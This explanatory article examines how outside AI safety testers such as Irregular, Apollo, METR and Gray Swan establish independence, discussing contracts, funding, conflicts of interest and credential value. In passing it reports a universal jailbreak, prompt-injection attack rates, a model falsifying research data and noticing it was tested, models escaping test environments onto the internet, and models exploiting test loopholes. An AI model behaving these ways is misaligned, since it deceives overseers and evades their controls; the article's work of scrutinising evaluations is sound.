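# How independent security testing firms for frontier AI developers establish credibility and independence

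## What do outside testing firms do for AI developers?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best available level. Before releasing a model, they test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in its safeguards. Some developers also let outside organisations run their own tests on the model, often in the last weeks or days before release. The developer then publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks and often summarises the outside testers' findings.

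Outside testing of AI models is new and mostly voluntary. OpenAI has given outsiders access to unreleased models since GPT-4, its 2023 model, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The case for outside testing is that developers have a conflict of interest, since each decides for itself when its model is safe enough to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outsiders can correct for this if they are free of the same pressure and good enough at the work, but both conditions need evidence.

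### Who the testers are

Irregular and Gray Swan are venture-backed companies. Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, specialises in testing how well models can hack. It announced an $80 million funding round in September 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Gray Swan builds software that attacks AI systems automatically, and uses it to test how easily a stranger can trick or hijack a model.

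Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by the model itself. Globes calls it a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, but Brundage and colleagues still listed it as a non-profit in January 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can finish on their own. SecureBio and Transluce are also non-profits. SecureBio tests models for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons, and Transluce focuses on tests that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

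The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, have also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

The field is tiny. Brundage and colleagues estimated that it probably had a few hundred full-time staff in total as of January 2026, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. Irregular has about 35, according to a PitchBook figure that Globes published in August 2026. UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, making it larger than METR and Apollo combined. Its US counterpart, CAISI, has substantially fewer resources.

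### What developers want from them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outside testing three purposes, which are confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body whose six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are AI developers, so the paper describes testing from the customers' point of view.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Outside reviewers may rerun the developer's tests, check whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures, or assess whether the results support the conclusion that a model is safe. OpenAI commissioned such a review in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it, to see how far a malicious user might get. Few organisations outside the big developers have the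 equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

To test robustness, an outside assessor checks whether the safety claim holds up under a different method. The Forum includes two activities in this category: open-ended testing, in which the assessor chooses the methods, and adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to break the model's protections as an attacker would.

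Supplementation is closer to ordinary contracting, in which the developer hires expertise or staff it lacks. For example, Dyno Therapeutics developed a test in which a model predicts which variants of a virus's protein shell will assemble properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of that test on its own model. Dyno was not assessing OpenAI's safety claims. An outside firm's name in a system card can therefore mean different things, and in a case like this one it is some evidence of the test's quality but very little evidence of independent scrutiny.

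### The tests themselves

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers often run it with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal lowers the raw score just as a wrong answer does. On an OpenAI biology test about errors in laboratory procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Developers have two main ways to prevent refusals. They can turn off the classifiers, which are filters that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, or they can supply a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer any request, however harmful. SecureBio had both kinds of access when it tested Astra.

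In a safeguard test, evaluators leave a model's protections on and try to get past them. UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5 in 2026. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests, and used it to extract forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had given them. They also had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, build a program that reapplied the jailbreak at every step of a long task, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). This is also the best argument for running capability evaluations without safeguards, because if an attacker can get past the safeguards, the model's underlying ability is what matters. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government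 evals* (2026).

Gray Swan tested Astra's safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or other material that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. Using 1,810 attacks from its collection, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

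Apollo tests what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. Apollo had three days for the whole job, and in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's output expressed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

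The classic test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. In Irregular's version, testers hide a "flag", usually a long random string of characters, in a file or in the memory of a practice system. They give the model a goal, a description of the system, tools such as the ability to run commands, and a limited number of moves. The run succeeds if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their results or its own output. The model can't guess the string or pass by falsely claiming success, and no expert has to judge the attack. Irregular writes most of the challenges itself to keep the solutions out of the models' training data. They range from "strawman" tasks, which only check that the model can follow simple instructions, to problems meant to challenge top professionals.

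Capture-the-flag exercises have limits. A model may reach the flag by a route the designers didn't intend, so ExploitGym, an academic set of such exercises, also checks whether the model used the intended flaw. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to ask whether these exercises test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Models have also been solving a growing share of the established tests, which is partly why Irregular's *FrontierCyber* presents a newer suite built on real products.

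### One engagement from contract to system card

Irregular's work on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how the pieces fit together.

A testing firm's work starts with a contract, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with testers. The tester signs a non-disclosure agreement, and both its results and the contract terms count as OpenAI's confidential information. It may publish research from the work only for non-commercial purposes and with OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI offers all its testers compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline it. The company says that no payment depends on the results.

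The developer then gives the testing firm access to the model. OpenAI wrote in its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that testers of o3, an earlier model, received early checkpoints (saved versions of a model from before it is finished) and later the final launch candidates. When the work calls for it, OpenAI also provides a helpful-only version or the model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues found that testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas aviation certification takes months.

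Irregular ran three suites of tests on Astra. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model must plan and complete an attack, recovering from failures along the way. The 22 "Atomic" challenges are short tasks that each test a single skill, such as avoiding detection. Irregular reported that the test environments were sealed off from the public internet. This was a somewhat sensitive point because OpenAI had disclosed in August that a misconfiguration in some earlier Irregular tests let models reach the internet.

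Astra solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On the long scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Some of Astra's solutions used zero-days, which are previously unreported flaws. Irregular is privately reporting these flaws to the affected companies so they can fix them.

Under OpenAI's terms the tester's results stay confidential until OpenAI approves a public version. In this case there are two public versions, and a reader can lay them side by side. The system card, a document with more than fifty figures, gives Irregular four short paragraphs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is longer and breaks the total down by predicted difficulty: Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top "Elite" class. (Those predictions look shaky. Astra did better on hard than on medium, and the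 older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.)

The system card also omits two points from Irregular's longer account. It lists browsers among the products Astra broke into, but leaves out Irregular's caveat that its set-up had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines malicious code, so a real attack would need a further flaw. It also leaves out Irregular's verdict that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". OpenAI itself rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached, and omitting the caveat made Astra look more dangerous, so it would be unfair to call the omissions a cover-up, but they do make the card a poor substitute for Irregular's account.

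Four paragraphs is also more than outside testing usually gets in this field. In the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic covers METR's testing of the model's ability to speed up AI research in one sentence, reporting that METR's findings were consistent with its own. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

### Independence and competence

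A tester is independent if no money, personal ties, contract terms or risk of losing access could distort its methods or findings. It is competent if it can find the problems a system has. The Frontier Model Forum rightly lists independence of judgment and appropriate expertise as separate requirements, since a tester can have either without the other.

In the Astra tests, for example, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning a product with all its defences in place. OpenAI's own security staff did see one when they let the model run with web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some of its usual defences, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The targets and conditions differed, so this doesn't show that Irregular's people are less skilled. But anyone relying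 only on Irregular's result would have underestimated the model, and in this case OpenAI, the interested party, published the more alarming finding.

A test's result depends as much on the testers' effort as on their skill. In a UK AISI exercise on a practice network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at 100 million. A university laboratory with no ties to any developer would have produced an honest but much too reassuring report if it had stopped at 10 million. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's task length at roughly 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers noticed that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the test.

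Credibility and independence can also conflict. The developer knows best how to get the most out of its model, and OpenAI now sends testers guidance on doing so and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. A tester who accepts this help will probably measure the model more accurately, but will depend on the developer for part of the method.

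## How do the firms describe themselves, and what does that prove?

Most people who want to judge a testing firm have to start with what the firm has written about itself, because little else is public. Irregular is a good main example because it works for most of the leading developers and its pages contain nearly every kind of claim that firms in this field make.

### Irregular's account of itself

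Irregular calls itself "the first frontier security lab" and says its mission is "protecting the world" at a time of increasingly capable AI. Its About page includes the lines "Trusted by the world's leading AI labs" and "Backed by leading investors".

In September 2025, Irregular, which had recently changed its name from Pattern Labs, announced $80 million in funding from a group led by the American venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. The company also reported "millions in annual revenue" without giving a figure (Irregular, 2025). According to WSGR, the law firm that advised on the deal, the sum combined seed and Series A funding, the first two stages of venture funding. A source close to the deal told TechCrunch that the investment valued the company at $450 million (Brandom, 2025, *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*).

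A year later Irregular was raising money again, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the round, which was not yet final. Co-founder Omer Nevo said the company then had 50 employees. It had been in the news that summer because models had escaped from its test environments onto the internet, but Globes judged that the publicity had not hurt the company.

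Irregular wants to set security standards as well as run tests. In the headline of its 2025 funding announcement, it said the money was to "Set the Security Standards for Frontier AI". It already has one candidate for a standard, SOLVE, its framework for scoring how hard a hacking challenge is. Irregular says that the UK government uses SOLVE and that Anthropic used it to vet the hacking risks of Claude 4.

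Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists the rest of its credentials. OpenAI cites Irregular's tests in the system cards for three models, and Google DeepMind researchers have also cited Irregular. The company wrote a white paper with Anthropic on running models inside protected hardware, and a paper with RAND, an American research institute, on preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Irregular calls itself a "partner" to governments and says its staff include published AI scientists, national security experts and "world debate champions".

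One item on this list changed as others repeated it. The launch post names the three models as o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. The press release has "GPT-4 o3, o4 mini and GPT-5", with no comma after GPT-4. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* include the comma, which credits Irregular with a fourth model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the year Irregular was founded, so the addition is probably a typing error. The error is trivial, but a trade publication and the company's lead investor both repeated it, apparently without checking it. SiliconANGLE also repeated the press release's description of the RAND paper as "seminal" without attributing it. Kovacs, in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, was more careful, writing that Irregular "claims" its revenue and runs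 "what it calls" a frontier AI security lab.

### The other missions

Gray Swan says in *Research-First AI Security* that its mission is to "empower the world to use AI safely and securely". Its founders come from Carnegie Mellon University, where they did early research on tricking language models into misbehaving. "Now, we build the solution that protects them," the company writes. It sells Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's AI system, and Cygnal, which blocks attacks while the system runs. It also runs Arena, a public competition in which people attack models, which provides new material for both products.

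Apollo Research says in *About Apollo* that it aims to "secure frontier AI systems across development, deployment, and governance". It is particularly concerned about scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend. Apollo Research (2026) says it changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation because demand for its tests was growing and it thought a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It took money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a team to build monitoring software for AI coding agents. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of both the company and its funders, and it will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first independent director.

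METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well countermeasures work, so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. This is more useful than the other three statements because anyone can check whether METR publishes, but not whether Irregular is protecting the world.

METR also makes claims about money that, unlike a wish to empower the world, evidence could disprove. It says that it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove, and on the same page it acknowledges that developers give it "significant free tokens" for running their models. In *Why donate?*, METR says its range of donors keeps its evaluations "independent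 and trustworthy". This is a fundraising page, so METR has an interest in appearing independent, but a donor who found an undisclosed payment from OpenAI could show that its claim about funding was false.

### Could a weak firm claim the same?

A testing firm can be careless and miss problems, or it can be captured and play down the problems it finds to keep a customer. A credential is informative to the extent that a careless or captured firm would have trouble getting it. A mission statement is no evidence of care or independence, because either kind of firm could easily write one.

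By 2026 Irregular was naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as developers that trusted its work. These companies employ security experts who would have a fair chance of noticing shoddy testing, so their business is some evidence that Irregular is competent. It is no evidence against capture, because a developer has even less reason to leave a tester that goes easy on it. Irregular also depends on these clients, though dependence alone doesn't prove bias. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and it could not easily replace any of the four. After the escapes of summer 2026, Nevo said that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger, according to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026). That could mean the developers looked into the failures and found them forgivable, or that they want something different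 from a tester than the public does.

The meaning of "client" is also unclear. When Irregular was two years old, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "have hired" it. Yet in September 2026, describing the past year, Nevo told Globes that "Google and OpenAI have become our clients". Phrases like "trusted by" and "works with" could mean a paid contract, a free pilot or a research collaboration.

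Venture capitalists look for companies that will grow. A testing firm that has loyal customers but isn't independent of them might suit investors very well, and they would mind carelessness mainly if it reduced sales. Sequoia did make inquiries before investing in Irregular, but its evidence for the firm's quality begins "Customers tell us", so Sequoia is passing on what clients said.

A mention in a system card shows at least that the work took place, because the developer writes the card and decides whom to name in it. Whether it shows more depends on the detail. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini linked to METR's full report and labelled its own text a summary, so readers could compare the two. For Pattern Labs, the card gave three sets of scores and a conclusion but linked to no report. The scores are informative (o3 solved 23 of 36 challenges and none of the four hard ones), but readers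 have to take them on trust.

Irregular did publish its own short post on the o3 work. The post has no scores, but it adds a couple of observations, for instance that the models would sometimes find a key piece of information and then ignore it. Its verdict is also more broadly reassuring than the one OpenAI published. In OpenAI's card, Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give "only limited assistance" to a moderately skilled attacker, whereas Irregular wrote in its own post that the two models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool".

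A mention in a developer's system card is worth money to the tester. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, the company's announcement of a $40 million funding round, Link (2026) counted 11 recent system cards that cite Gray Swan. Jake Flomenberg of Wing Venture Capital, one of the investors, gave the cards as a reason for ordinary businesses to buy the company's products. A developer that names a tester therefore gives it advertising on top of any fee, and can choose not to name it next time.

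A published paper is better evidence of competence, because other experts can read it and a careless firm would struggle to write a good one. But the word "cited" needs checking, because Irregular was only a supplier for the Google DeepMind paper on its list, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), and assessed nothing. All eight authors worked at DeepMind. They obtained 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and ran a Gemini model on them, which solved 11. DeepMind evidently thought the challenges good enough to build a benchmark on, which counts in Irregular's favour, and Irregular's launch post does say that the researchers used its platform. The white paper with Anthropic is similarly limited. It shows expertise, but it was a shared project with a company whose models Irregular tests.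 The RAND paper raises less concern on this point, since RAND has no frontier model to sell.

Governments employ specialists and gain nothing from a lenient verdict on a private company's model, so the UK's use of SOLVE, Irregular's scoring method, is probably better evidence of the firm's credibility than a developer's use of it. But a government can adopt a good scoring method from a firm that is lenient with its customers. The word "partner", like "client", can also describe many kinds of relationship. METR describes its work for the European Union's AI Office more precisely, as a technical assistance contract that supplies a small part of its income.

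**Press and prizes.** Apollo lists coverage by the BBC, *The Economist* and *Nature* among others, which mostly shows that deceptive AI is newsworthy. In 2026 Irregular announced a place on the Forbes AI 50 Brink List of 20 promising startups, "curated in partnership with Sequoia Capital and Meritech Capital". Sequoia led Irregular's funding round, but the announcement names it only as a curator. The criteria were business promise, early traction and technical differentiation, so even an impartial jury would not have been assessing whether Irregular's tests are honest.

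### "Side by side" and "independent"

Irregular's press release describes the company as working "side by side" with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sequoia, an investor, goes further and describes Irregular as "embedding directly" with the developers and becoming "an indispensable partner in the race toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the developers' goal of a machine with human-level ability in all areas). Investors have reason to advertise this, because a supplier that customers can't do without is a good investment. But a partner in a race wants its side to win, which makes it awkward to also describe the firm as a check on the developers.

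Irregular does not use the word "independent" in its launch post or its funding announcement, but its customer Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, does. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section headed "Irregular Independent Cyber External Evaluation". Beam succeeded at between 43% and 60% of Irregular's shorter tasks, depending on the category, and finished none of the long attack scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model did not materially change the threat from hackers, which seems reasonable given those results, and Reflection cited the findings as consistent with its own rating of the risk as "Limited". But the word "independent" in the heading establishes only that Irregular and Reflection are separate companies.

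Working closely with a developer has real advantages. Apollo Research argues that outsiders who see only the finished model will miss problems that arise earlier in its development, and that testers therefore need the kind of access employees have. It calls this "independent evaluators working inside frontier AI developers", and in 2026 it announced a trial in which six of its staff would spend four months within OpenAI. Because working inside a developer seems to conflict with independence, Apollo attaches conditions to the arrangement. The team is to publish two reports and has the right to explain what its findings can and can't establish. Readers will be able to see whether the reports appear and whether they contain anything unwelcome to OpenAI.

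Publication rights wouldn't solve another problem with Irregular's partnership. Nevo told Globes that the company now helps train its customers' models to make them safer. If Irregular later tests a model it helped train, it will be evaluating some of its own work. Gray Swan sells both attack testing and defences, so it could face the same problem with any customer that buys both. Neither arrangement is disreputable, and people who know how to break a system are often the best at fixing it. But the same conflict of interest is why financial auditors face restrictions on keeping the books they audit.

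### How much each claim should move a reader

A hypothetical example shows how much these signals can differ. In it, half of 200 testing firms are rigorous, meaning that they would find a serious problem and report it plainly. A reader who picks a firm at random has a 50% chance of picking a rigorous one.

Now suppose that system cards mention 90% of the rigorous firms and 70% of the others, since developers have little reason to drop a lenient tester. That makes 90 rigorous firms and 70 others, so the chance that a mentioned firm is rigorous is 90 out of 160, or about 56%, up from 50%.

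Suppose instead the reader learns that a firm has published a finding against a paying client. Say only 30% of rigorous firms have done so, because contracts often prevent publication and some models have no embarrassing fault to find. Say 5% of the other firms have, because careless firms tend to miss the fault and captured ones keep quiet. Of the firms with such a finding, 30 are then rigorous and 5 are not, so the chance that the firm is rigorous rises to 30 out of 35, or about 86%.

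The signal's strength depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how impressive the credential sounds. That ratio is about 1.3 for the system card and 6 for the adverse finding. In this example, a system card mention is more useful as an entry requirement than as a distinction, because a firm without one would fall to 25%.

A developer that is satisfied with a tester tends to name it again for its next model, so repeated mentions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. If Gray Swan's mentions in 11 system cards were independent evidence of this strength, they would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 94%. Gray Swan's announcement names three developers behind the cards: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Counting one decision per developer raises confidence to only 68%, and even that is too high if the three consider whom the others use.

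The 5% is the figure most open to challenge. Companies that sell protection against AI attacks benefit when AI looks dangerous, so a careless one might publish an alarming but false result. If 15% of the weaker firms had an adverse finding to show, the chance would rise only to 67%. The higher figure is justified only for findings that harmed the tester's own interests, for example by losing a client's goodwill, and that others have confirmed.

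### What a new firm can show

Irregular could fairly object that this is too much to ask. The company was founded in 2023, and the field is hardly older. A young accounting firm can point to its licence and a laboratory to its accreditation, but a young AI tester can point only to its customers, backers and staff's CVs. An honest and skilful firm would put much the same things on its website, so it would be unfair to hold ordinary marketing against Irregular.

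Confidentiality makes the problem worse. OpenAI's terms require testers to get written approval before publishing, and full details of a successful attack might help other attackers. If a developer quietly fixes a flaw that a tester found before launch, the public may never hear of the tester's best work. In the invented example, which allows for this, a firm with no published finding against a client falls only from 50% to about 42%, so the lack of one should count only slightly against the firm.

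Outsiders can't tell, however, whether a firm is keeping quiet to protect its clients' secrets or to protect itself. In August 2026, for example, a reporter asked Irregular whether the flaw behind its test-environment failures had affected clients other than the three already known. A spokesperson replied that an investigation was under way and that they could not "go into further details", according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

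A tester can still tell the public a lot without breaking a client's confidentiality. It can publish its rules on conflicts of interest, as METR has done, or its norms on confidentiality and communicating results, as Apollo did in November 2025. It can also state who paid for a test and who had the right to edit the report. These disclosures give outsiders specific statements to hold the firm to, though they don't prove that its work is good.

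## Do payment and personal ties to developers bias the findings?

No published study appears to have measured whether AI testers go easier on the developers that pay them. The available evidence is an incomplete set of disclosures by the testers and some very good research on other industries where companies choose and pay their own inspectors. In those industries, payment biased the results, in one case severely.

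### Where the money comes from

Brundage and colleagues describe the field's income as a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. The mix varies a lot between testers.

METR relies on donations rather than developers' money. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. The donors it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI.

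METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such donations. Barnes admitted in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the example of free model access, which several developers provide for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them.

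Donated money can still come from people who have invested in a developer. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organizations for their support. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* reports that it recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo. A donor two steps away from a test has little opportunity to influence it, so this tie is weak compared with a fee. But the ban on METR's About page covers gifts from developers' employees, not from their shareholders.

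Apollo Research began with grants and has moved towards fees and investment. In May 2024 it reported a contract with UK AISI to develop tests for deception. That December, it was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). A year later, Apollo Research said in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it tests to pay a fair market rate, refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, and takes no grants or investments from those organisations outside the testing contracts. In January 2026 it announced its conversion into a for-profit company with venture funding, although it expects philanthropy to keep supporting its governance work and some of its research.

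Irregular and Gray Swan get their money from customers and venture capital. Irregular didn't break down its revenue by client when it announced the figure in 2025, so outsiders can't work out how much it would lose if OpenAI left. Neither company appears to have published a conflict-of-interest policy like Apollo's. Private companies seldom publish such policies, so the absence is little evidence of how these two behave, but it means readers have no published standard to judge them against.

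Transluce's latest project is a six-week pilot, due to begin in early December 2026, in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, but OpenAI will provide the computing power, devices and desks.

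Government testers don't need to keep developers as clients. UK AISI argues that outside evaluations often gain legitimacy from the absence of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test for. That fairly describes its own position towards any single developer, but the British government has an interest in the industry. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services, and it hopes to attract their investment.

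### How a tie can become a bias

If a developer pays the same fee whatever the result, the tester has little reason to soften its findings on a single test. But the developer can respond to a damning report by hiring another firm for the next test, so a tester that wants repeat work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, their work can turn into rubber-stamping, and that the bias may be unconscious.

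Unconscious bias would be hard to spot in AI testing because the work involves many judgement calls. The tester decides how long to keep improving the prompts, whether a partly successful attack counts, and whether to call the help a model gives an attacker "limited" or "meaningful". A tester who wanted to please the client could make each of these choices in the client's favour and still defend it honestly.

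Testers that take no fees still depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers need good relations with a developer to see its future models, which creates an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger the relationship. Transluce, for example, intends to follow its pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but the details are still open, so it could lose that opportunity if the pilot strains the relationship. Free computing credits create a similar weakness. A model given a bigger computing budget often does better on a test, so a developer could make its model look less dangerous by giving testers fewer credits.

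A tester that also sells advice or products to the company it tests could lose that business as well as its testing fee. The standard cautionary example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

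Apollo has mixed the two kinds of work since its early days. In 2024 it was attacking an OpenAI service before launch to find weaknesses, while also consulting for an AI developer on deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' goals. Its newer business, selling monitoring software, increases the potential conflict of interest. Apollo wants to sell the software first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and some of the most valuable customers could be the developers whose models it tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the web page announcing its latest work inside OpenAI, has a banner inviting visitors to try Watcher, the monitoring product. Apollo's policy against grants and investments from the companies it tests doesn't obviously cover product sales.

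Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, responds to part of this concern in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post that accompanied the conversion. He argues that some tools both make advanced AI safer and turn a profit, so the two incentives align in at least some cases. That seems right about the tools, since a monitor that misses sabotage is a bad product and customers may eventually notice. But it doesn't settle what happens when Apollo's testers find something embarrassing about a company that its sales staff are trying to win as a customer. Apollo keeps the product team separate from its research, and the independent director on its board has a mandate to put the mission first. These are sensible safeguards, but they have existed for less than a year.

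Selling defences can also push a tester towards alarming findings, and a charity whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may feel similar pressure. METR's downward revision of GPT-5.4's task length is one counterexample. A firm like Gray Swan wants its clients' goodwill and also wants the public to worry. These two pressures may partly offset each other, but there is no guarantee that they cancel out.

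### Shares and job moves

Individual testers can also have a financial stake in a developer. Koivula and Tlaie note that some people with the right skills come from AI companies and often can't sell their shares for a certain period. They may therefore join a testing organisation with much of their wealth still in a developer's shares.

Apollo bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. As written, the rule does not cover interests in that organisation's competitors. A tester who holds Anthropic shares could work on an evaluation of OpenAI, and would stand to gain a little if OpenAI's model looked bad, because the two are among the few companies competing for the same customers.

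METR needs to hire from the developers. Barnes explained that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained their models, so METR has to compete with the developers for researchers who can follow those arguments. In September 2026, Joe Benton announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. METR also recruited from Google DeepMind around the same time.

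Benton argues in the post that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, including Anthropic, Benton's former employer, and attributes Anthropic's better record on incidents partly to luck. Employees who leave over a disagreement may judge their old company more harshly than an outsider would, while others may go easier on former colleagues. METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk report that autumn. A reviewer who had recently joined METR from Anthropic would understand the material better than almost any outsider, but would also be judging the work of friends.

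Moves from tester to developer look more dangerous, because a tester might go easy on a company in the hope of a job. There is good evidence on this from finance. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before changing jobs, these analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but they did not do this for the other companies they covered.

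The effect doesn't appear everywhere. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied lawyers who left the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, for private law firms. The evidence was mostly consistent with the idea that ambitious lawyers pursue cases more aggressively to show their skill. An AI tester might likewise impress a future employer by finding serious flaws in its model. But a tester who moves to a developer is in the same position as the credit analysts, who joined companies they had rated, whereas the SEC lawyers joined firms that defend companies against the SEC.

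Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and assessors in either direction, during which they can't work on matters involving their old or new employer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocol. OpenAI also screens Transluce's visiting staff for conflicts of interest and must approve each of them. It has good security reasons to vet people who will work in its offices, but it is odd for the company under assessment to help decide whether its assessors are impartial.

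In a field this small, cooling-off periods exclude experts who are hard to replace. If a testing firm has four people who understand a developer's training methods and two of them came from that developer, a strict rule halves the team. For staff who come from a developer, a better compromise is probably to let them explain the technical background while somebody else decides what the evidence shows. A waiting period makes more sense for staff who leave to join a developer, because it is meant to remove the temptation to go easy on that company in the hope of a job.

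### How many clients would be enough?

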